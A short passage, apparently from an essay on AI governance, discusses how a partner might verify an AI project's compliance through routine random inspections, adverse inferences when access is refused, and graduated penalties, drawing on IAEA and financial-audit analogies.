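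A fixed number of short-notice inspections each year, some of them at random, would make requests routine, so they would not imply an accusation the way the IAEA's special inspections did. The partner and the project should also agree in advance what happens if the project refuses one. The project might have ten days to explain itself to a referee whom both sides trust. Financial auditors qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a company withholds evidence they need. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, with a fair process for resolving disputes.

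Iraq is a reason for the partner not to treat such an inference as proof. Baker and colleagues describe a range of responses to ambiguous evidence. The overseer can first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts, and then investigate the suspicious area more closely or demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it can ask the project to switch off some of its computers during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a project can't accumulate many small ambiguous violations without consequence.

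Small penalties are also more credible when a partner depends on the project for its security. Both sides know that the partner is unlikely to abandon the project over one withheld document. But the partner could carry out a threat to hold back a quarterly payment until the referee has seen the document.
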